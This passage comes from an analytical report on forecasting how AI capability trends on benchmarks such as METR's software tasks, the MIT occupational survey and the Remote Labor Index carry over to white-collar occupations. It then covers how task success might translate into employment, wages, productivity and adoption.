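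The Remote Labor Index has the same problem to a greater degree. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long each had taken a professional and found that each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took minutes to finish other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and coding.

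The slight rise is weak evidence because each group had few passes. Claude Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects, so four equal groups would average nine or ten passes each, and a group could easily differ from that by two or three by chance. The lack of a clear fall is more convincing because it appears for several models.

Within each field, pass rates may still fall as projects get longer, even if the overall trend doesn't show it. Suppose models are good at illustration and bad at audio, and illustration projects take longer. Pass rates could then rise with length overall even though long illustration projects are harder than short ones. Someone forecasting one kind of freelance work should check the trend within that field, though the index has only about ten projects per field (240 projects across 23 fields).

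A job's price doesn't work as a substitute for the time it takes either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between what a client paid and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. This surprised METR because the skills involved seem close to those in its own software tests. The relationship between task size and success can evidently disappear even within software when the measure of size changes.

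Where longer tasks aren't harder, forecasters should state the success rate and how fast it is rising, as the Center for AI Safety does with its automation rate.

### Differences between occupations

The MIT survey is the best source for comparing occupations, because workers in all of them used the same nine-point scale. Mertens and colleagues report results for 22 job families, of which these are a selection:

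| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average task length | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (0.20) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 (0.06) |
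| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (0.07) |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 (0.11) |

Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate, at 69.0%. The rate covers only tasks where a language model could help, such as writing up a repair, so it doesn't mean that AI is better at mechanics' jobs than at managers'.

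#### Levels

Success rates clearly differ between job families. For most white-collar families with thousands of ratings, a ten-point gap is far too large to be chance. Task length explains some of the difference. The average computing task takes about six times as long as the average office support task, which explains roughly half of the gap in success between them, given how quickly success falls with task length in the survey. Task length doesn't explain why law ranks last, since business and financial tasks are longer on average than legal tasks but have a higher success rate.

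At the survey's pace of 0.411 in log-odds a year, law is about one year behind the overall average of 60%, and office support is about five months ahead. These gaps are short compared with the uncertainty in the forecast dates. They hold only if law improves as fast as everything else, which can't be established from the survey.

METR found long time horizons in software, but computing tasks score below average in the MIT survey. The survey's models could not run code or open a repository, and many of the tasks were probably plans or documents. A field can therefore be ahead on one test and behind on another, so "AI is best at software" is not a safe assumption when estimating AI's level in other fields.

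#### Slopes

The slope is significantly negative (between −0.14 and −0.39) in about half of the families and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the others. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the slopes "differ sharply" and that the relationship between success and task length is "not portable across labor market domains".

Their data support this less strongly than the wording implies. A slope indistinguishable from zero may also be indistinguishable from −0.27. For law, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.46, so legal tasks could have the same slope as management tasks. Some of the variation is bound to be chance, because the smaller families have few ratings. Farming has 175, and building and grounds cleaning has 355. Each worker rated five answers to the same example, so farming's ratings come from about 35 examples.

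The published slopes and standard errors are enough for a rough test of whether the families' slopes differ. The test statistic is the sum of each slope's squared distance from the average, with distances measured in standard errors and the average giving more weight to precise estimates. If all 22 families had the same true slope, the sum should be about 21. The actual sum is about 29, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high roughly one time in nine. The true slopes may well differ, but this is not strong evidence that they do.

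The weighted average of the slopes within occupations is −0.19, shallower than the survey's overall slope of −0.27, so part of the overall slope comes from comparing occupations with long, difficult tasks to those with short, easy ones. A forecaster working on a single occupation with few ratings would do better to start from −0.19 than from that occupation's own estimate. The large and well-supported difference in slopes is between the MIT and METR studies.

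### Whether other fields improve as fast

In July 2025, METR looked for trends outside its own tests, using nine existing benchmarks with published scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. Time horizons in science questions, contest mathematics and programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were roughly 50 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

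A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. If each takes four months, computer use is nearly two years behind software, which matches METR's estimate. The gap might have closed faster than that. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and a problem that specific may have a specific fix.

The agreement between fields is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the result depends on assuming the kind of transfer that a forecaster would want to test. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For those, including OSWorld, METR assumed the slope was the same as in its software tests. If the true slope were half as steep, the same rise in scores would mean twice as many doublings and a doubling time half as long.

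The choice of benchmarks could also favor fields where progress is fast. People build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and they may choose fields where they expect improvement soon. Self-driving was the only field where METR used a measure of real-world performance, and it improved by far the most slowly. One case is too few to generalize from, especially since driving is physical. METR also noted that the benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

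#### Comparing rates on one scale

Doubling times depend on the slope, so it is safer to compare how much the log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks rise each year. METR's doubling times convert to this scale if each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which is the slope for a typical model.

| Test | Period | Yearly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, frontier models | May 2024 to August 2025 | 0.41 |
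| GDPval, OpenAI models | May 2024 to August 2025 | 1.2 |
| METR software tasks (109-day doubling time) | Models since 2024 | 2.0 |
| Remote Labor Index, best score (2.5% to 41.3%) | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.2 |

These rates differ by a factor of eight. The estimate of 0.56 a year for METR's long-run trend, which used the slope of −1.08, now looks too low, because a seven-month doubling time at 0.6 per doubling gives about 1.0 a year.

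Some of the differences come from how and when the studies measured progress, not from the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index covers a later period and improved its test setup over time. The MIT survey counts several of the best models in each quarter, while METR and the Remote Labor Index track the best result so far. Careless ratings also reduce the measured gain in the MIT survey.

How quickly a benchmark score rises depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them in a short time, whereas the same progress raises the score slowly if the tasks range from trivial to impossible. Most occupations include tasks of very mixed difficulty, so progress in them will probably look slower than on a narrow benchmark, even when the models are improving at the same speed.

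The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of rate. Raising success from 60% to 90% takes 4.4 years at the MIT rate, 1.5 years at the GDPval rate and 11 months at the METR rate. The MIT rate is the natural choice for written office tasks that workers judge, and using METR's instead would make the forecast date more than three years earlier.

Within the MIT survey, the rate seems to transfer fairly well. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved on older ones by broadly similar amounts in most job families, with a few exceptions. For management, the number of ratings should be enough to measure the yearly gain to within about 0.12 either way. For law, the margin is about 0.4, so the data could not distinguish no progress from progress at twice the average pace. (Both margins scale up the published standard error for the smaller samples, and ignore errors shared by all the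 ratings of one model.)

### Work that is hard to check

The main argument against transfer is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can run a program's tests or check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, and developers can train a model on millions of such problems. Nobody can score a choice of research direction that way, because it may take years to find out whether it was a good one. Epoch AI gives a similar reason why the acceleration it found may not be general.

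METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models were improving at evaluation design, though. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". The designs could improve this much and still not be useful, since a researcher may not choose to run a design that is only nearly good enough. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and METR had only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

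Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people who expect hard-to-check tasks to stop AI progress mistake weaker performance for slower improvement. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. One of his examples is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, which compares how experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

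On Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. This progress is fast but hard to extrapolate, because the log-odds of a zero score are undefined and a yearly gain can't be calculated from the two results. The gap between this 16% and the 50% that legal workers accepted in the MIT survey also shows how much the score depends on the task format. A model that can write an acceptable short answer to a legal question may still be unable to handle a legal matter that involves several documents.

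Todd also gives a reason to expect trends to carry over to other work. He argues that some tasks are only harder to check, not impossible, so the usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and that models apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks elsewhere. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

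His examples are good evidence that improvement isn't limited to mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence that judgment is improving at the same rate, because benchmarks cover only tasks whose answers can be scored. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a developer can train a model to predict the scores. No benchmark covers the decisions that are hardest to check, such as which product to develop or whom to promote.

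Forecasters can place an occupation by how soon someone finds out whether the work was good and how many past examples have a known result. Reconciling bank accounts does well on both, because the totals either match or don't, and companies have years of records. Merger advice does badly, because deals are rare and it is often unclear even years later whether the advice was right. The same accountant may do both kinds of work, so a single rate of progress for "accounting" could be wrong for both.

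### How realistic the software tasks are

METR's trend may not hold even for ordinary software work. Nathan Witkin has criticized METR's tasks as unrealistic. If he is right, the time horizons measure performance on a simplified version of the job, and a forecaster who applies them to another field makes two uncertain inferences, one from METR's tasks to real software work and one from software work to the other field.

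METR's own research gives some support to this criticism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness lowers performance without slowing its improvement. This is METR's best answer to the criticism, but it covers only the range of messiness in its tests, and most real projects are messier than that.

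METR doesn't claim that its horizons describe a normal working day, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its November update includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new set are estimates.

Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on work that the company's own researchers give them. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That puts the 50% horizon at around two hours. METR's estimate of a working week is at least ten times longer, though the two figures may be for different models.

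Success also varied widely between related tasks within AI research at the same company. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An estimate for either task based on the success rate of the whole field could be off by 30 points.

This variation complicates Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with internal ones at an 80% success rate. The internal horizons were only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If agents nearly always fail a fifth of the tasks at every length, they can't reach 80%. A few kinds of work that agents can't yet do could make the 80% horizon very short even if agents can handle much longer tasks of other kinds. Critics also told Naam that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

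A forecast depends most on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant. If it stays at 33-fold, the size Naam found for OpenAI, AI performance on real work would trail benchmarks by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest doubling time. In 2025, METR said it didn't know whether performance on real work lagged by a constant factor or was improving more slowly. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, which points to slower improvement.

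The evidence is limited to four months at one company, and harder tasks could plausibly explain the slow rise in the success rate. Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents and probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate would rise slowly even if the agents were getting better quickly. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving an older model a sample of the new tasks.

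### What a forecaster can borrow for each kind of work

Some parts of white-collar work have no usable measurements. None of these tests follows an adviser and a client over several years. They also measure little of the tacit context that experienced staff know but have never written down. Epoch AI's trials on its own work come closest, but they cover one small organization.

A success rate is an incomplete measure for decisions that a person must answer for, such as signing an audit or approving a loan. A model might choose correctly more often than a person and still make rare mistakes that cost more than its correct decisions save. Measuring the cost of those mistakes would take many more cases than any of these benchmarks has.

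| Kind of work | Evidence that a trend transfers | What to borrow, or what to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks with checkable results | Direct | METR's slope and rate; a much lower level for employees' real projects |
| Self-contained writing and planning in management, finance, education and office support | Direct | The job family's success rate in the MIT survey and the survey's yearly gain; no time horizon |
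| Design and multimedia projects from a written brief | Direct | The Remote Labor Index's automation rate and recent growth; no time horizon |
| Operating office software on screen | Plausible | A rate similar to software's from a much lower level, based on 2025 data and an assumed slope |
| Legal work | Plausible | A level below the office average; the MIT yearly gain only as an assumption |
| Choosing research directions, designing evaluations and similar judgment | Plausible | The direction of progress, but no rate |
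| Long client relationships | Nothing measured | Whether clients stay and do well over a year or more |
| Work that needs tacit context | Almost nothing measured | Success on the same tasks with and without an experienced colleague's help |
| Decisions that somebody must answer for | Nothing measured | The cost of rare mistakes, across thousands of decisions |

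## Getting from completed tasks to jobs

Even if AI succeeds on 90% of white-collar tasks by 2030, white-collar employment could rise, fall or stay the same. The outcome depends on how much of the working week those tasks fill, what it costs to check the results and connect AI to a firm's records, and whether customers buy more of the work once it gets cheaper.

Many readers have mistaken a 2013 estimate of what machines could do for a forecast of job losses. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. They were judging what machines might be technically able to do over a decade or two, and did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. The figure may also have understated exposure. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, write that advances in AI have renewed concerns that earlier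 forecasts missed some exposed occupations.

### How much of the job the tasks fill

An insurance claims team might have ten tasks, of which AI can do nine. If the tenth, settling disputed claims, takes half the team's hours, AI can do 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the work by hours. If the people who settle disputes also earn twice as much per hour as their colleagues, the nine tasks account for only a third of the wage bill.

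All three figures describe the same team, but the most dramatic-sounding one is the least useful to an employer. To convert a task forecast into hours or pay, a forecaster needs to know how long people spend on each task and what they earn. The MIT success rates include neither.

The tasks AI can't complete also limit how far a firm can cut staff. Matthias Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks language models can't do, so he expects firms to reorganize work between people and AI.

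### When every task has to go right

If a job needs ten independent tasks and AI succeeds on each one 90% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.9^10 = 0.35.

If a job consists of ten tasks, each with an independent 90% chance of success, about two jobs in three would contain at least one failure. For all ten tasks to succeed 90% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99%. The MIT curve for 90-minute tasks reaches that rate nearly six years after it reaches 90%.

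Independence is a strong assumption because failures often have a common cause. If the model lacks a customer's file, it may fail at every task that concerns that customer and do well on tasks for other customers. In the extreme case, the model fails every task in one job out of ten and completes every task in the other nine, so a ten-task job succeeds 90% of the time.

A model can also fail the same task every time. If it always completes the other nine tasks in the job, its average success rate is 90%, but it never finishes the whole job. An employer would probably still prefer this to the 35% case, because a person can do the tenth task and leave the rest to the model.

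The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a reviewer catches and fixes half of the failures, each task comes out right 95% of the time, and all ten come out right 60% of the time. If the reviewer fixes nine in ten failures, all ten tasks come out right 90% of the time. The 35% is therefore a reasonable warning about unsupervised work, but it underestimates what a person and a model can do together.

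### What checking costs

Correction takes time, of course. Suppose that checking an output takes 30% of the time needed to do the task, and that a person has to redo any failed output from scratch. The GDPval formula, without the model's own working time, then gives these results:

| Success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
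| 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Raising the success rate from 60% to 90% doubles the time saved, from 30% to 60%. Raising it to 100% adds only ten more points, because most of the remaining time is spent on checking. To save more than 70%, the firm has to check faster or check only some of the work.

Whether an employer can stop checking AI's work depends on what a mistake costs. If an undetected failure costs twice as much as doing the task, it makes sense to stop checking once the AI's success rate passes 70%. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is about 97%. An employer might therefore let AI write meeting notes unsupervised years before letting it file tax returns, even if its success rate on both were the same. These thresholds assume that the checker catches every failure. Checking is worth less if the checker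 misses some.

### The last mile

Before a model can handle insurance claims, somebody has to connect it to the firm's records, decide what it may see and change, test it on the firm's own cases and arrange for people to deal with its failures. Neil Thompson calls this work the "last mile". He argues in an interview with Lorica, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), that adoption lags behind what AI can do and that the fixed costs of deploying it favor large firms.

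An invented example shows how much firm size can matter. Each worker spends five hours a week on a task, at $50 an hour, and AI saves 60% of that time. The firm saves $7,500 per worker over 50 weeks. If connecting the model costs $300,000, a firm with ten such workers recovers the money in four years, while a firm with 200 recovers it in about ten weeks.

At 60% success, when AI saves only 30% of the time, the small firm would need eight years to recover the cost of connecting it. A better model cuts that to four years, but this may still not persuade the owner, particularly if the software might be out of date by then. The cost of connecting could fall sharply if agents learn to use a firm's existing programs on screen, as a new employee would. A forecaster should therefore treat this cost as a separate trend from the success rate.

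### When cheaper work creates more demand

AI covers half of the claims team's hours and saves 60% of those, so each claim takes 30% less labor. The number of claims depends mostly on how many accidents people have, which cheaper processing won't change much, so the insurer would need about 30% fewer hours.

For software or illustration, a lower price might attract many new customers. If each unit of work takes 30% less labor, demand has to rise by 43% to keep total hours the same. How much it rises depends on the price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage increase in demand when the price falls by 1%. If labor is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, total hours fall by 16% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 20% with an elasticity of 1.5.

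Radiology is the usual example of a failed job forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the report.

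The example shows that AI can become common in an occupation without shrinking it. It is weaker evidence that cheaper scans created the extra demand, because an aging population also needs more scans.

### Why it matters which tasks AI takes over

The number of tasks AI takes over isn't enough to predict wages. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that wages depend on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the original mix of tasks.

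If automation removes a job's easier tasks, fewer people are qualified to do the harder work that remains, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. Removing the most demanding tasks lets more people do the job, which tends to lower wages and raise employment. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages can fall in the second case even though the automation makes workers more productive.

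Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly the simpler part of their job and kept work such as tracking down discrepancies. Their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices, which had required more skill than the rest of their work, and their wages fell while their numbers rose. According to the MIT Stone Center, the same pattern holds across occupations generally.

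The same task can be relatively easy for one job and hard for another. For example, summarizing case documents is probably among a lawyer's simpler tasks but among a legal secretary's harder ones. If AI takes over this task with the same success rate in both jobs, the theory predicts that lawyers' pay will rise and secretaries' pay will fall.

This is hard to combine with the forecasts so far, because the MIT survey measures how long a task takes, not how much expertise it needs compared with the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson's evidence also comes from decades in which computers took over routine work, so the pattern may not hold if AI takes over easy and demanding tasks at once.

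### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists can combine several of these steps in one formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that both estimate the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital:

productivity gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labor's share of the value.

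Daron Acemoglu used 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which multiply to 6.8%. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ tenfold.

AI's capabilities affect these estimates most directly through the share of tasks exposed to AI. Tripling Acemoglu's share to match Aghion and Bunel's would raise his estimate of the productivity gain only to about 2%. Most of the remaining difference between the two estimates comes from how many exposed tasks are worth automating and how much money automating them saves.

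#### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anthropic Institute, September 2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues go further and include wages and unemployment. They assume a path for AI's abilities and use from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, and calculate the consequences with a model of the US economy. When AI replaces workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, they have to look for other jobs, many of them in other occupations.

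| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's labor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
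| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| White-collar employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

Without AI, the model has growth of 2% a year and unemployment of 3.8%.

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect about half of all white-collar work by 2030, yet unemployment rises by less than one percentage point. People do most of the work without AI, and most of those who lose their jobs find new ones. So, at least in this model, a forecast that AI will be able to do half of white-collar work is compatible with a fairly ordinary labor market.

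The adoption assumption matters as much as the capability assumption. If AI could affect 50% of work, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20% of that, as in the modest scenario, they would do 10% of all work with AI, less than the 12% in the substantial scenario.

Unemployment also depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if white-collar wages could fall freely, they would end up more than 42% below where they would be without AI, and white-collar unemployment would be 2.6%. If wages were very slow to fall, they would end up slightly above that no-AI level, and unemployment would reach 24%. The assumptions about AI are the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of its abilities would not be enough to predict the unemployment rate.

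Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model also doesn't use success rates as inputs, so someone who trusts the MIT projection of 94% on 90-minute tasks would still have to decide what share of all work that represents. The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside economists. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that were already visible.

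### How much people use AI at work

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026.

Other sources give quite different levels because they count different things:

- Late in 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

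- At about the same time, 41% of individuals in a separate survey reported using generative AI for work, as Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes.

- In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup.

- The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. These data come from Ramp, which provides company cards and payment software, and its customers may be keener on new technology than most firms.

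Daily use is the most relevant of these figures for employment, because people who rarely use a chatbot have not automated their work with it. Frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, although most see no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

AI use also varies with firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates recent averages of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. The gap fits Thompson's point about fixed costs, but a large firm is also more likely to have at least one department that uses AI. Size makes little difference below about 50 employees, perhaps because small firms mostly use ready-made tools that cost little to set up.

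A forecaster could extend the Census series in the same way as a success rate. From 24.6%, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches half of all businesses around December 2028, and a straight line reaches it in October 2029. But the survey question has changed twice, and a curve fitted across either change could show growth in AI use that came only from the new wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the broader question raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18%. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

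Asking firms about their plans may predict AI use over the next six months better than fitting a curve. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with what they later did. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

### What has happened to employment so far

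Most firms report that AI has not changed their total employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% saw no change. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many jobs each firm added or cut. The survey also predates most of the models released in 2026.

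*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

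Young workers may be an exception. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a forecasting website, cites Stanford University researchers who argue that AI has already affected early-career work, and researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale who have not found strong signs of an effect. Both could be right, because a fall in hiring for a few entry-level jobs would hardly show in overall employment. The median Metaculus forecast is that AI and other changes will leave US employment 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

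Two explanations could reconcile these small effects with the rapid rise in benchmark scores. Adoption may lag behind capability, in which case larger effects are still to come. Or benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office, in which case firms that adopt it gain less than the scores imply.

People currently use AI too little for employment data to show whether the benchmarks are accurate. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If their staff use it about as much, even doubling what people get done in that time would raise output by less than 4%, which few executives would notice. We would therefore expect effects this small today even if the benchmarks were accurate.

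Separate evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate performance on real work. For example, models had low success rates on tasks set by OpenAI's own researchers, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Slow adoption and this gap between benchmarks and real work are probably both part of the explanation for the lack of job losses so far. Slow adoption seems enough to explain it, but the gap matters more for how large the losses could become.

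Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios also comes after 2027, so employment figures that show little change in 2026 don't rule out the extreme one. Firms that already use AI heavily should provide earlier evidence. In the Census data, the information sector, which includes software and publishing, was the only one where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change in employment. If adoption is the main obstacle, the effects at firms that use AI heavily should keep growing as they connect it to more of their work, even without better models. If the benchmarks overstate what AI can do, those effects should level off until the models improve.
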